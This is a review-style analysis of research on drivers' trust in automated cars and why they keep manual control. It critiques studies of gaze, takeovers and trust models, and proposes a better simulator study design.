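The distrusting group had 14 women and six men, and the trusting group had the reverse. In one of Manchon and colleagues' statistical models, women looked at the road less than men. If that is right, the imbalance hid part of the effect of distrust, because the distrusting group watched the road more despite having more women. But the model was fitted to nearly 565,000 moments from only 38 people, the researchers advise caution about its significance levels, and their other analyses found no effect of gender. Balancing the groups by gender beforehand would have avoided this uncertainty.

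The participants had also read a description of a Level 4 car, and the car never issued a takeover request. A Level 3 driver expects a takeover request sooner or later, which gives anyone a practical reason to look up from a book. Both groups would probably watch the road more at Level 3, but it is harder to guess whether the difference between them would grow or shrink.

### Drivers who can take over at will

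Ebinger and colleagues let drivers in their Level 3 simulator switch the automation off at any time. They chose the NDRT, watching YouTube videos on a tablet, but didn't require drivers to do it. In the risky drive, drivers trusted the system less, looked less at the video and took over more often than in the sunny drive (3.32 times on average, against 1.32; see the figures in the previous section). The takeover comparison seems to cover 34 of the 40 drivers and the gaze comparison 33, judging by the degrees of freedom.

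Drivers took over more than once on average, even in a quarter of an hour of sunny weather with a highly reliable system. Manchon and colleagues' simulator blocked takeovers, so it would have shown these drivers only looking at the road. This is fairly direct evidence that blocking takeovers hides a common behavior.

Counting takeovers can also make a driver who rejects the automation look more comfortable with it than one who keeps trying it. A driver who switches it off in the first minute and never returns to it has one takeover, while a driver with four takeovers must have switched it back on at least three times. The share of the drive spent in manual control would rank these two drivers correctly.

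The risky drive changed the weather, the car's lane keeping and the participants' apparent pay at the same time. The pay is a particular problem because half of it seemed to depend on overall driving performance, so participants may have taken the wheel to drive well, whatever they thought of the automation. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.) The automation also performed worse, with the car drifting towards the lane marking, so the fall in trust was at least partly justified. It is not possible to tell from these data which of the three changes had the largest effect.

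Every participant drove the sunny route before the risky one. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order cannot have produced the result, because trust normally grows with use and should have been higher in the second drive. That argument is reasonable for trust but less convincing for the video, since people may have tired of it after 15 minutes, and a flawless first drive may have made the first drift more alarming. Half the participants should have had the risky drive first to control for these effects.

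#### Recovery after a failure

Twice in the third drive, the car swerved right into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The first swerve came about two minutes into the drive for half the drivers and about ten minutes in for the others. Among the drivers with early failures, trust was already rising significantly ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising over the next two ratings. By contrast, drivers looked at the road when the car failed and returned to the video just as quickly when it recovered, so their monitoring did not differ between the start and end of the drive.

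Drivers thus seem to have gone back to the video before they had fully regained their trust. Ebinger and colleagues say they cannot tell whether trust and monitoring recover at different speeds, because they recorded gaze in one-minute blocks that did not line up with the swerves but collected trust ratings at fixed intervals after them.

Trust fell by 31% of its previous value after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, which is not a significant difference. With about 20 drivers in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so the study rules out only a large effect of timing.

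#### Who is responsible

Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that they could do other things while the car drove but remained responsible for driving safely. That is stricter than Level 3 requires, and a driver who takes the instruction seriously will look up often even if they trust the car. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a real Level 3 driver would watch. The instruction was the same in both drives, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

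### Drivers who can leave the system off

Drivers keep the most manual control by leaving the automation off, but few experiments let them do this. Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023) gave drivers that choice in *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality*. Thirty-eight people drove a Tesla with Level 2 automation around a 24 km course on public roads north of Berlin and used the system as they pleased. Experimenters in the car noted what they did during six intervals of about two minutes each.

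Drivers used no automation in 5% of the motorway intervals and 13% of the rural ones. They handed over both steering and speed in 76% of motorway intervals and 63% of rural ones, and speed alone in the rest. Drivers can therefore keep partial manual control, steering while the car controls speed and distance.

Drivers' trust ratings for an interval correlated only modestly with handing over control, at .25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Their ratings of the system's usefulness correlated more strongly, at .43, or about 18%. The experimenters asked for the ratings after each interval, so higher ratings may have led drivers to use the system, but using it may also have raised the ratings. Halama and colleagues also suspect that the chance to drive an automated car attracted people who were keen to use it. With so few refusals, there was little variation for trust to explain.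 Because the system was Level 2, everyone had to watch the road throughout, so the study provides no evidence about monitoring.

Refusal seems to have been even rarer in the week of simulated commuting. Large, Burnett and colleagues report in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* that drivers quickly handed over control, though they could have kept it on all five days. Average trust was 5.4 out of 7 on the first day. Drivers filled in the questionnaire after each drive, so they had already spent more than 20 minutes with the automation available, and the rating doesn't show what they thought before they tried the car. Trust then rose slowly, with ratings on the last three days significantly higher than on the second.

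Gaze changed more, with participants directing almost 70% of their looking time at their own activities on Monday and more than 80% by Friday. A single-session study would have overstated how much these people watch the road once they are used to the car.

On the Thursday, thick fog made the sensors fail and the car gave drivers ten seconds to take over. They drove by hand for eight to ten minutes until the fog cleared, and could then choose whether to hand control back to the car. Trust did not fall that day or the next. Ebinger and colleagues found that trust fell by about a third when the car swerved, but that car left its lane without warning, whereas the car in the fog detected its limit and asked drivers to take over, as they had been told to expect. Manchon and colleagues note that several studies found no loss of trust after takeover requests, though at least one found a loss when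 requests were repeated.

The commuters were mostly staff and postgraduates at the University of Nottingham, with an average age of 32. They had volunteered to spend a week in an automated car, so few of them are likely to have distrusted it much at the start. The study therefore provides good evidence about how quickly willing people get used to the car, but hardly any about drivers who would keep manual control.

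#### Comparing figures between studies

The table shows why gaze figures from different experiments can't be lined up as a scale of trust.

| Drivers | What the researchers told them | Share of looking time on NDRTs |
|---|---|---|
| Large and colleagues, first day | They might have to resume control, with appropriate notice | Almost 70% |
| Large and colleagues, fifth day | The same | Over 80% |
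| Manchon and colleagues, trusting group | The car was Level 4 | 62.8% |
| Manchon and colleagues, distrusting group | The same | 50% |
| Ebinger and colleagues, sunny drive | They remained responsible for safety | 42% |
| Ebinger and colleagues, risky drive | The same | 27% |

Drivers in one simulator who were not selected for their level of trust looked at their own activities more than the most trusting drivers did in another. Ebinger and colleagues' sunny drive and the first day in Nottingham differ by about 27 points, roughly twice the gap between Manchon and colleagues' trusting and distrusting groups. People allowed to bring their own phones probably find them more absorbing than a researcher's tablet, and the instructions, roads and ways of coding gaze also differ. We can therefore learn much about trust only from comparisons within one study, under one set of rules.

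### Whether trust causes the watching

None of these studies changed drivers' trust. Manchon and colleagues grouped people by the trust they already had, and those who distrust automated cars may differ in other ways that make them watch the road. In a 2018 experiment, Körber, Baseler and Bengler tried to change trust by giving 40 drivers different introductions to the same Level 3 simulator.

FAAC's *Driver Research*, a blog post from a simulator company, describes how researchers tried to lower trust in one of two groups of drivers. Both groups watched a video, read a text and took a practice drive of about two minutes. The video for the group meant to trust less ended with someone taking over control. This group read that a takeover was possible at any time, while the other group read that it was unlikely. In the practice drive, the group meant to trust less had to take over at short notice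 to avoid a broken-down vehicle, while the other group was asked to take over on an empty road.

The drivers then spent 17 minutes on a motorway with a non-driving-related task. The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the trust-promoted group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the task. When a critical situation came, they took over on average more than a second later than the other group, and six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

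Because the researchers chose which introduction each driver received, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between people who already differ. It shows that the introduction changed how much drivers watched the road. Trust may have been the reason, but the introductions also differed in other ways. One group had practised an emergency and learned that another could come at any moment, and according to FAAC the researchers had reminded it that drivers are responsible at all times. A sensible driver who had heard all that would look up more often even if their opinion of the car had not changed. To isolate trust, an experiment would have to give both groups the same practice drive and the same instructions about responsibility, and vary only what they hear about how reliable the car is.

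The sources also disagree about which group took over more often. The drive included two harmless situations in which taking over was optional. Körber and colleagues reported that the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 times higher in the trust-promoted group in one situation and five times higher in the other. (If half of the trust-lowered group took over, odds 3.65 times higher would mean that about 78% of the trust-promoted group did.) FAAC reports that the trust-lowered group took control more often, which is what one would expect and fits the gaze results better. Until someone checks the direction against the full article's tables, neither version is reliable enough to include in a summary of how trust affects takeovers.

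### Studies that find no link between trust and monitoring

Several studies have found that drivers who trust the car watch it less. In the 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues, the 35 participants also checked on the automation less as their trust rose over the session. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, found the same relationship, and drivers with more trust also had lower electrodermal activity, a measure of how much the skin sweats under arousal. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, low-trust drivers scanned the driving areas more often, and high-trust drivers watched videos for longer. The low-trust drivers also reported a higher mental workload and had wider pupils early on, a common sign of mental effort, so supervising a car they doubted was apparently tiring.

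Ebinger and colleagues cite three studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and two that did not. Tang and colleagues' study of 30 drivers, described in the previous section, found no reliable correlation between trust questionnaires and gaze. In the test-track study described above, the relationship was reversed.

Small samples alone could explain much of this disagreement. If the true correlation between trust and road watching were −.3, a respectable size for a link between an attitude and a behaviour, a study of 35 drivers would detect it only about 42% of the time. Studies that did detect it would tend to overstate it, because in a sample that small only a correlation stronger than about .33 is significant. A handful of positive studies and a couple of null ones is roughly what we should expect from a moderate link, so these mixed results are not good evidence against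 a moderate link or for a strong one.

Some null results probably have other causes. A sample of enthusiasts contains too little distrust to show a correlation. An assigned task can keep drivers' eyes in one place regardless of their trust. The result can also depend on whether researchers count glances or time them, as it did for Manchon and colleagues. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, adds that glances indicate trust only in situations where trust is at stake. It also reports inconsistent results from studies that tried to infer trust from the pattern of eye movements.

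Trusting drivers therefore seem to watch the road less on average. But a driver who watches the road does not necessarily distrust the car, and none of these studies supports judging an individual driver's trust by whether they do so.

### A study that would observe all three behaviours

Manchon and colleagues recruited people who distrusted the car but did not let them drive manually. The commuters in Nottingham could drive manually but mostly did not want to. A better study would recruit people with real doubts and let them act on those doubts. A design like the one below should work in an ordinary simulator.

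**Participants.** Researchers should send a trust questionnaire to several hundred licensed drivers and choose about 120 from across the range of scores, with extra places for low scorers and a balance of men and women within each band. They should measure trust again when the drivers arrive and use that as the starting score. With 120 drivers, a study has close to an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .25. The extra low scorers are needed because refusal may be rare. If one driver in twenty would never switch the system on, a random sample of 40 has a 13% chance of including no such drivers.

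Experimenters should tell drivers that they need not watch the road while the system is on, that they must respond to a takeover request, and that they may drive by hand for as long as they like. The instructions should leave out who is to blame for a crash unless the study is about blame. Paying everyone a flat fee avoids giving drivers a financial reason to keep manual control.

Participants should drive five half-hour commutes on separate days, each with about 20 minutes of motorway on which the system is available, and bring whatever they would like to do. The same events, such as a car cutting in, should happen at the same places on the route whether the participant or the system is driving. Each trip should end with a takeover request before the exit. Participants steering by hand will experience the events differently, so the analysis has to treat them separately. On a sixth day, the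 researchers should lock the automation on for everyone, with their consent, to see where the people who had refused it look when they have no choice. This day has to come last because it may change what participants do afterwards.

**Records.** Each behaviour needs its own data and its own summary figure.

| Behaviour | What to record | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the system off | When the system became available and when, if ever, the driver activated it | Share of drivers who never activated it on a given day, and the typical delay for the rest |
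| Taking back control | Every return to manual control, any request that came before it, and the time until reactivation | Unrequested takeovers per hour of automated driving, and the share of available time spent in manual control |
| Watching the road | Where the driver is looking and what they are doing, coded separately every tenth of a second | Share of automated time with eyes on the road or the car, with and without an NDRT under way |

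The log should include pedal, indicator and steering inputs, so that takeover requests the driver triggered are not counted as requests that the system initiated. If the NDRT runs on a tablet, the log should also record when the driver pauses it. Ebinger and colleagues noticed that people had to stop the video by hand when something went wrong, and a pause marks the moment when a driver decided the road needed attention.

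After each drive, researchers can show the driver the recording of every unrequested takeover and ask what prompted it. The logs can show that the driver took the wheel two seconds after a lorry moved over, but the driver may say the lorry had nothing to do with it and they wanted to change lanes.

A passenger can also change how a driver behaves. Large, Harvey and colleagues ran Level 3 journeys with 18 established pairs of driver and passenger in *Two For The Road*. Figures from a study of commuters driving alone may not hold for a family outing.

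Simulators involve no real danger, which is presumably a large part of what distrusting drivers worry about. Any money left would be best spent on repeating one of the free-choice drives with 20 or 30 of the same people on a real motorway with a hidden driver, as in Gothenburg. If those who read a novel in the simulator put it away on the road, the simulator figures for road watching are too low, and the road figures are the ones to use.

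## How to explain why a driver keeps manual control

A car's log can record that a driver left the system off for a whole motorway trip, but not why. An influential explanation is that people use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and otherwise keep manual control. It comes from experiments that Lee and Moray ran in the early 1990s on a simulated pasteurization plant.

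### Weighing trust against self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments on a plant whose operators could leave each of three controllers on automatic or do its work by hand. In a later version, the controllers ran two pumps and a heater, and the aim was to process as much orange juice as possible without burning it. A fault kept affecting operators' trust for several trials. Their choices between automatic and manual control followed their trust and self-confidence together, and this held again with different faults. Operators also checked more often on controllers they did not trust.

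Lee and Moray turned this into an equation in 1994, which Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, write out. In words, it is:

*automatic use now = φ × automatic use last time + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + chance variation*

The φ term represents inertia, people's tendency to carry on as they did before. A₁ is the weight given to the gap between trust and self-confidence. The individual bias is a person's leaning towards automatic or manual control, regardless of their current ratings. With all these terms, Lee's model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automation.

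Trust and self-confidence alone do not explain that much. An operator who left a pump on automatic in one trial will probably do so in the next, so past use alone would predict a good deal. The range does not show how much each term contributes. Lee also identified the operators' biases in the same analysis that used them to fit the data. However, the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they probably reflect something real about each person.

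Trust alone is a poor predictor of how much people use automation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged published correlations between trust and use and got .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance. In Lee and Moray's 1992 data on 18 operators, the correlations were slightly negative (−.17 to −.23), though with so few people they could easily be chance. These figures are compatible with Lee's model because they compare different people on trust alone, while the model follows operators over time and allows for their self-confidence and bias. In Patton's own experiments on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

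### A worked example

A simplified formula shows how the parts combine. Suppose that a driver rates their trust in the car (*T*) and their confidence in their own driving (*S*) from 0 to 10. A personal bias (*b*) is negative if the driver leans towards manual control. The chance of handing over is then:

P(automation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*T* − *S* + *b*)))

This formula is only an illustration. Nobody has fitted it to drivers, and the ratings below are invented.

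A driver with a trust of 6, a self-confidence of 8 and no bias has a total of −2, so the chance of handing over control is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 12%. If the driver's trust rises to 8, the total is 0 and the chance is 50%. Adding a bias of −1 lowers it to 27%. The table also includes a less confident driver, Claire, who trusts the car but loves driving, and Marc, who doubts the car but is tired after a night shift.

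| Driver | Trust | Self-confidence | Bias | Chance of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident driver with some doubts | 6 | 8 | 0 | 12% |
| The same driver with more trust | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| The same driver, now leaning towards manual control | 8 | 8 | −1 | 27% |
| Unconfident driver with the same doubts | 6 | 4 | 0 | 88% |
| Claire | 7 | 7 | −2 | 12% |
| Marc | 3 | 3 | +1 | 73% |

Two drivers with a trust score of 6 make opposite choices because one is confident of driving well and the other is not. Claire trusts the car far more than Marc does but is much less likely to use the automation, so an analyst who knew only their trust scores would mispredict both drivers' choices.

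The effect of extra trust also depends on how much the driver already trusts the automation. For someone with a self-confidence of 8 and no bias, raising trust from 8 to 9 increases the chance of handing over from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases the chance only from 2% to 5%. A study could therefore build trust in its most distrustful drivers and barely change their behavior.

The formula leaves out inertia, which can matter as much as the ratings. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, found that the 24 people in a later plant experiment tended to spend a whole trial in either automatic or manual control. Their model reproduces this pattern by having people switch to automatic only when their trust exceeds their self-confidence by a certain margin, and back to manual only when it falls short by the same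 margin. Two people with equal trust and self-confidence can therefore use different modes, because each stays in the mode they started in. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance, although Gao and Lee chose some of its settings because they fitted the data.

### How far plant operators resemble drivers

Both plant operators and Level 3 drivers can switch between automatic and manual control when they like, and both bear the consequences. However, trials in the later plant experiment began in automatic control, so inertia favoured automation, whereas UN Regulation 157 requires the system to be off each time the driver starts the car, so inertia favours manual control. A model fitted to the plant data could therefore overestimate how many drivers hand control to the automation, even if it describes their attitudes correctly.

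Plant operators and drivers also learn about the automation differently. Each plant trial began in automatic control, so every operator saw how well the controllers worked. A driver who never activates a Level 3 system doesn't see how well it works. In Gao and Lee's model, when people get no new information, their belief about the automation drifts back to what they first thought. Suppose a driver first rates the car 4 out of 10, raises the rating to 8 after some good trips, and then stops using the automation. If the gap between the current and first ratings shrinks by a fifth each week, the rating falls to about 6 after three weeks and 4.4 after ten. But this part of the model is almost untested, because even extreme changes to the rate of drift hardly altered the model's fit to the plant data.

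Self-confidence probably works differently in driving too. People were learning to run the plant during the experiment, while most drivers have years of practice and a settled opinion of their own skill. Lee and See describe an experiment closer to driving, in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people in a familiar city, where their self-confidence was high, than in an unfamiliar one. Drivers may therefore be least forgiving of the car's errors on their daily commute, where free time is most valuable.

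Some results contradict the idea that people simply compare the two ratings. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on a system they trusted less than themselves, and another study suggesting that operators with high trust and high self-confidence prefer more automation. In their own model, trained on 340 people in a game-like task, the comparison also failed to cover every case. The formula above gives a driver with two ratings of 8 and one with two ratings of 3 the same 50% chance of handing over control. If these results apply to cars, the first driver is more likely to hand over. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* cites newer research suggesting that more self-confident people may match their trust to a system's abilities more accurately.

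A researcher should therefore record both ratings separately, as well as calculating the difference between them. This takes only two questions. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, used Lee and Moray's two questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Believers, oscillators and disbelievers

Another approach is to group drivers into types. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, put 70 university students through two drives of about 15 minutes in a desktop Level 3 simulator. There were eight hazards, such as deer or a bus stopping suddenly. In one condition, the car correctly issued a takeover request for all eight. In a second, four of its eight requests were false alarms. In a third, it missed four of the hazards. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every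 25 seconds.

Avetisyan and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm on 48 variables to sort the students into three groups with similar members. The "believers" had fairly high trust that tended to rise. The "oscillators" began with the most trust, but it rose and fell with the car's latest performance. The "disbelievers" began with low trust, which stayed low or fell. All answers in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1.

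| | Oscillators (23) | Believers (31) | Disbelievers (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the drive** | | | |
| General tendency to trust automated cars | .67 | .53 | .40 |
| Would rather keep manual control | .39 | .57 | .76 |
| Could confidently do other things | .61 | .48 | .26 |
| Would hand over when bored | .70 | .67 | .52 |
| Would hand over when tired | .79 | .74 | .59 |
| **During the drive** | | | |
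| Average trust | .61 | .69 | .45 |
| **After the drive** | | | |
| Anxious | .66 | .38 | .70 |
| Confused | .56 | .24 | .68 |

Avetisyan and colleagues concluded that the disbelievers were unwilling to delegate the driving or do non-driving-related tasks. They base this on ratings for manual control and for doing other things, which they describe as coming from the experiment itself. But the students gave those ratings before the drive, so the ratings are predictions. The researchers assigned Tetris as the non-driving-related task, and the article does not report how much anyone played, or whether the disbelievers took back control more often without a request. The students had also been told that the car might fail and that they should stay vigilant, which is stricter than Level 3 requires.

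The disbelievers' other answers don't suggest a general refusal either. They averaged .59 for handing over when tired, which is above the middle of the scale, and .52 for handing over when bored. The believers averaged .57 for keeping manual control but had the highest trust during the drive. This fits the manual-control item's weak loading on the nine-item scale, because a person can prefer to drive and still trust the car.

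Comparing the groups' answers about manual control and other activities is also circular, because those questions were among the 48 variables that formed the groups. The groups were bound to differ on questions like these, and the article's many significance tests have the same problem. Avetisyan and colleagues checked the groups with a second model, which predicted who belonged to which group with an accuracy of .89. That model used the same variables, so its accuracy shows only that the boundaries between the groups are easy to relearn. The most influential variable was whether the car had worked properly, issued false alarms or missed hazards. The profiles therefore partly reflect what happened to each student, and someone who was a disbeliever after four missed hazards might have been a believer in a car that worked properly.

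#### What emotions and fault-finding add

After the drive, the students rated 19 emotions that automated cars might cause them. Believers were much less nervous, anxious and confused than the others. Disbelievers and oscillators were about equally anxious (.70 and .66) but had answered very differently about keeping manual control (.76 and .39), so anxiety alone cannot explain the wish to drive. Some of the anxiety may have come from the mistakes the car made during the drive.

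The disbelievers also described themselves as more inclined to find fault with others (.62, against .39 for oscillators and .38 for believers). Avetisyan and colleagues present this as part of a difference in the personality trait of agreeableness, but the *p* value they report for that trait (.033) doesn't match their F value. F(2, 67) = 2.452 gives a *p* of about .09, which is not significant.

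The evidence for the fault-finding question alone is stronger. The article gives its *p* as .015 in the text and .000 in a table, and a calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives about .014. But with ten personality questions, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one result that strong even if none of them were related to the groups. The question was also one of the variables used to cluster the drivers into groups. It is reasonable to test on new drivers whether distrustful drivers tend to find fault, but there is no basis yet for treating them as fault-finders.

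Avetisyan and colleagues also say that disbelievers were confident they would drive better than the car, but the study did not measure drivers' confidence in their own driving. On the closest question, whether the car would provide more safety, disbelievers (.39) differed only slightly from believers (.45). The profiles therefore can't be used to test Lee and Moray's model.

### Reasons for keeping manual control

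The formula is more useful for sorting reasons than for predicting what a driver will do. A reason can lower trust, raise self-confidence or act as a bias towards manual control. The table below proposes one of these categories for each reason and a question to help identify it.

| Reason | What it changes | Question for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the car's ability | Lowers trust | What would the car get wrong on this road? |
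| Not understanding the system | Lowers trust or makes it unstable | When will the car ask you to take over, and what happens if you don't? |
| Fear | Lowers trust | How would you feel with the system on and no other traffic? |
| Overrated driving skill | Raises self-confidence | Would you handle a sudden cut-in better than the car? |
| Enjoyment of driving | Bias towards manual control | Would you still drive if the car never made a mistake? |
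| Responsibility | Bias towards manual control | Would you hand over if the manufacturer paid for any crash? |
| Little use for the system | Bias towards manual control | What would you do with the free time? |

#### Doubt, confusion and fear

Doubt about the car's ability is the reason with the most evidence. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Level 2 systems about why they switched them off. A count of key terms in the transcripts found 138 mentions of anticipated failure and 75 of bad weather, against 17 of enjoying manual driving. One person could account for several mentions, and the category for anticipated failure also includes feeling unsafe and lacking trust, which mixes doubt with fear. The interviewees were also early adopters, according to an earlier version of the study, *Why do drivers and automation disengage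 the automation?* (2023). The results therefore show why people who like automation interrupt it, and people who never turn it on may have other reasons.

*Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 survey of a more ordinary group, 277 drivers waiting at car maintenance shops in the Chinese city of Hefei. About 20% had low or extremely low trust in the safety of automated driving, and 52% chose the middle option. The drivers also rated how willing they would be to take over from a Level 3 car in various situations. They were most willing in bad weather (4.08 out of 5), followed by difficult road conditions (3.80), negative states such as being upset (2.99) and a good mood (2.68).

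In the method section, a lower score means a stronger wish to take over, but in the discussion a higher score does. The averages for the individual questions show that the discussion is correct. The bad-weather questions average about 1.92, and 6 − 1.92 = 4.08, so the researchers reversed the scores.

Drivers who trusted the automation more were less willing to take over in bad weather (a correlation of −.32) and difficult road conditions (−.25). Those who thought a crash more likely also trusted it slightly less. But none of the drivers had used a Level 3 car, and they had seen only a 28-second video, so their doubts came from what they imagined or had heard.

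It is less clear how often drivers keep manual control because they do not understand the system. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that disbelievers may not understand how the car works, but they did not test anyone's knowledge. In Hefei, drivers without a degree were more willing than graduates to take over in difficult road conditions (4.00 against 3.71). Feng and colleagues attribute this to graduates knowing more about the technology, but they did not measure knowledge either, and income or occupation could also explain the difference. A short quiz about the system would show whether distrusting drivers misunderstand it or understand its limits well.

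Fear can reduce a driver's trust even when the driver has no belief about what the car will do. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a study by Myers and colleagues in which anxiety lowered people's trust but anger and guilt did not. *Scared to Trust?* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) treats anxiety, depressiveness and a poor opinion of oneself as possible predictors of trust in automated driving. These are characteristics of the driver, so improving the car may do little to change them.

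Most people who have tried Level 3 functions, however, do not seem to be afraid. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* reports that in L3Pilot, a project that tested such functions, over 80% of respondents felt safe with the system active and over 60% felt safe during takeovers. But frightened people are less likely to volunteer for such a test, so these figures are weak evidence of how common fear is among drivers who refuse to use the system.

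#### Overrated driving skill

Many drivers overestimate how well they drive. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* describes a study in which most American and Swedish participants considered themselves safer and more skilled drivers than the others in their group. In Finland and the Netherlands, candidates who failed the driving test had largely overestimated their skill. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

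In the Hefei survey, drivers' self-efficacy, their belief that they can manage various driving tasks, was almost unrelated to their willingness to take over, with correlations between −.10 and .06. The survey therefore does not support the idea that an inflated opinion of oneself makes manual control more attractive. Feng and colleagues had expected confident drivers to trust the car less, but these drivers trusted it slightly more, with a path coefficient of .12 (the strength of one link in a statistical model, where 1 would be very strong). Multiplying this by the coefficient from trust to taking over in bad weather, −.22, gives an indirect effect of about −.03, which is too small to matter. In their discussion, Feng and colleagues nevertheless suggest that drivers with more self-efficacy have a greater wish to be in control, which is the opposite of what their model shows.

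The survey is a weak test of Lee and Moray's idea. Its self-efficacy questions cover tasks such as parallel parking and driving at night, and a driver can feel able to do all of these and still think the car would do them better. The scores are also suspect, because the article describes a scale from 1 to 7 but reports averages as high as 7.59 for single questions. A better test would have drivers compare themselves with the car in specific situations, then measure how well they handle those situations in a simulator.

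#### Enjoyment and usefulness

A driver may keep manual control because they enjoy driving, without having any complaint about the car. Nordhoff's study includes 17 mentions of this reason among people who paid for automation, far fewer than mentions of anticipated failure. Enjoyment may be a more common reason among people who never bought such a system, whom the study did not cover.

Feng and colleagues thought that drivers in a good mood take over for the pleasure of driving and that trust has little to do with it. Their data don't clearly support this, because trust correlated negatively with taking over in a good mood (−.21), though their model for that situation was not significant. The correlation between trust and taking over in a negative state was not significant (−.11).

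In all four situations, perceived usefulness, meaning how much a driver thinks the system would help them, correlated more strongly with willingness to take over (−.39 to −.57) than trust did (−.11 to −.32). Halama and colleagues found the same pattern in the Tesla drivers they observed. Some drivers may therefore keep control because the system is of little use to them. Someone who gets carsick when reading can't use 20 free minutes to read, and a driver who leaves the motorway after two junctions has little time to watch a film.

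#### Responsibility

People may be reluctant to delegate a task if they expect to take the blame when it goes wrong. Lee and See describe a pasteurization experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which operators could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when operators thought the partner was a machine. One explanation is that they thought they shared responsibility with a human partner but were solely responsible when the partner was a machine.

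This is only an interpretation, and it comes from research on a plant rather than on driving. Still, Level 3 drivers have reason to worry, since they may be considered the cause of a crash if they ignore a takeover request. Researchers have often varied what they tell drivers about responsibility, but they have always changed other things too, as the previous section showed. An experiment that changed only who pays for a crash would show how much this reason matters.

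Passengers can add to a driver's sense of responsibility. Nordhoff counted 28 mentions of passengers' discomfort as a reason for switching the system off, more than the number for enjoyment of driving. A driver who trusts the car completely may still take the wheel because a passenger is uneasy.

#### Asking drivers for their reasons

Existing questions cover some of these reasons. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, asked Level 2 users whether they switch the system off because they don't trust it, enjoy driving, are bored or sleepy, don't need it, or find it distracting or confusing. Their questions leave out responsibility and drivers' belief in their own superior skill, so a Level 3 study should add both. Drivers should be able to choose several reasons and rank them. Researchers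 should ask soon after the event, because people asked weeks later may give the reason that sounds most sensible.

### When distrust is correct

Low trust is justified when it matches what the car can do in the situation the driver has in mind. In Avetisyan and colleagues' simulator, students whose car missed four of eight hazards had good reason to doubt it, but a student with equally low trust whose car had handled all eight correctly would have been misjudging it. The disbeliever group did not exactly match any one of the three conditions, so a student's membership in it does not show whether their doubts were justified.

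Correct distrust is usually specific. A driver may reasonably doubt the car in heavy rain but not on a dry road, or for a week after an update. Nordhoff counted 35 mentions of new software releases, after which some users tested the system's limits or stopped using it for a while. This is sensible if the update has changed how the car drives. Similarly, a fault in one controller did not lower plant operators' trust in other, independent controllers. Whether doubts formed in a Level 2 car should extend to a Level 3 car depends on how much the two systems have in common.

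A driver can also keep doubts that were justified at first but became wrong when the system improved. According to Lee and See, trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour, and people who find a system unreliable at first trust it less even after it improves.

A driver who judges the car correctly can still choose badly, because a good choice also depends on how well they would drive by hand. Suppose a car deserves a 6 out of 10 in dense traffic and its driver rates it 6. If the driver believes they would score 8 but would really score 5, they will drive by hand and do worse than the car, even though their trust in it is perfectly calibrated. Another driver may underrate the same car at 3 but still be right to keep control, because they would score 8 by hand.

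To find out whether a driver's distrust is justified, a researcher can ask for a prediction and check it against records. For example, the researcher could ask how many of the next 100 cut-ins the car would handle without help. A driver who says 60 when the true figure is 99 underestimates the car. If the driver says 99 and still won't hand over control, more evidence of the car's reliability is unlikely to change their mind.

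## How to check the explanation against cars on the road

Mercedes and BMW both sold Level 3 systems but left them out of new models in 2026. Drivers seem to have made little use of the systems, possibly because they distrusted them. Another possible reason is that the systems worked in so few conditions that trust hardly mattered. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system approved for German roads, initially worked only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h, outside roadworks and behind another vehicle. Drivers on an open motorway could not use it then, whether or not they trusted it.

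### Thirty first-time users on a German motorway

Most of the experiments described so far used simulators or hidden drivers. Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, put 30 people behind the wheel of a Mercedes EQS with a working Drive Pilot on the A60 motorway. The 21 men and nine women were 21 to 69 years old, and none had driven a Level 3 car before. They watched a two-minute video about the system and drove about 25 km to get used to the car. Then they drove a 17 km loop that took them twice over a 4 km stretch where they could use the system. All drives took place during the morning or late-afternoon commute, when traffic was more likely to be slow enough to use it.

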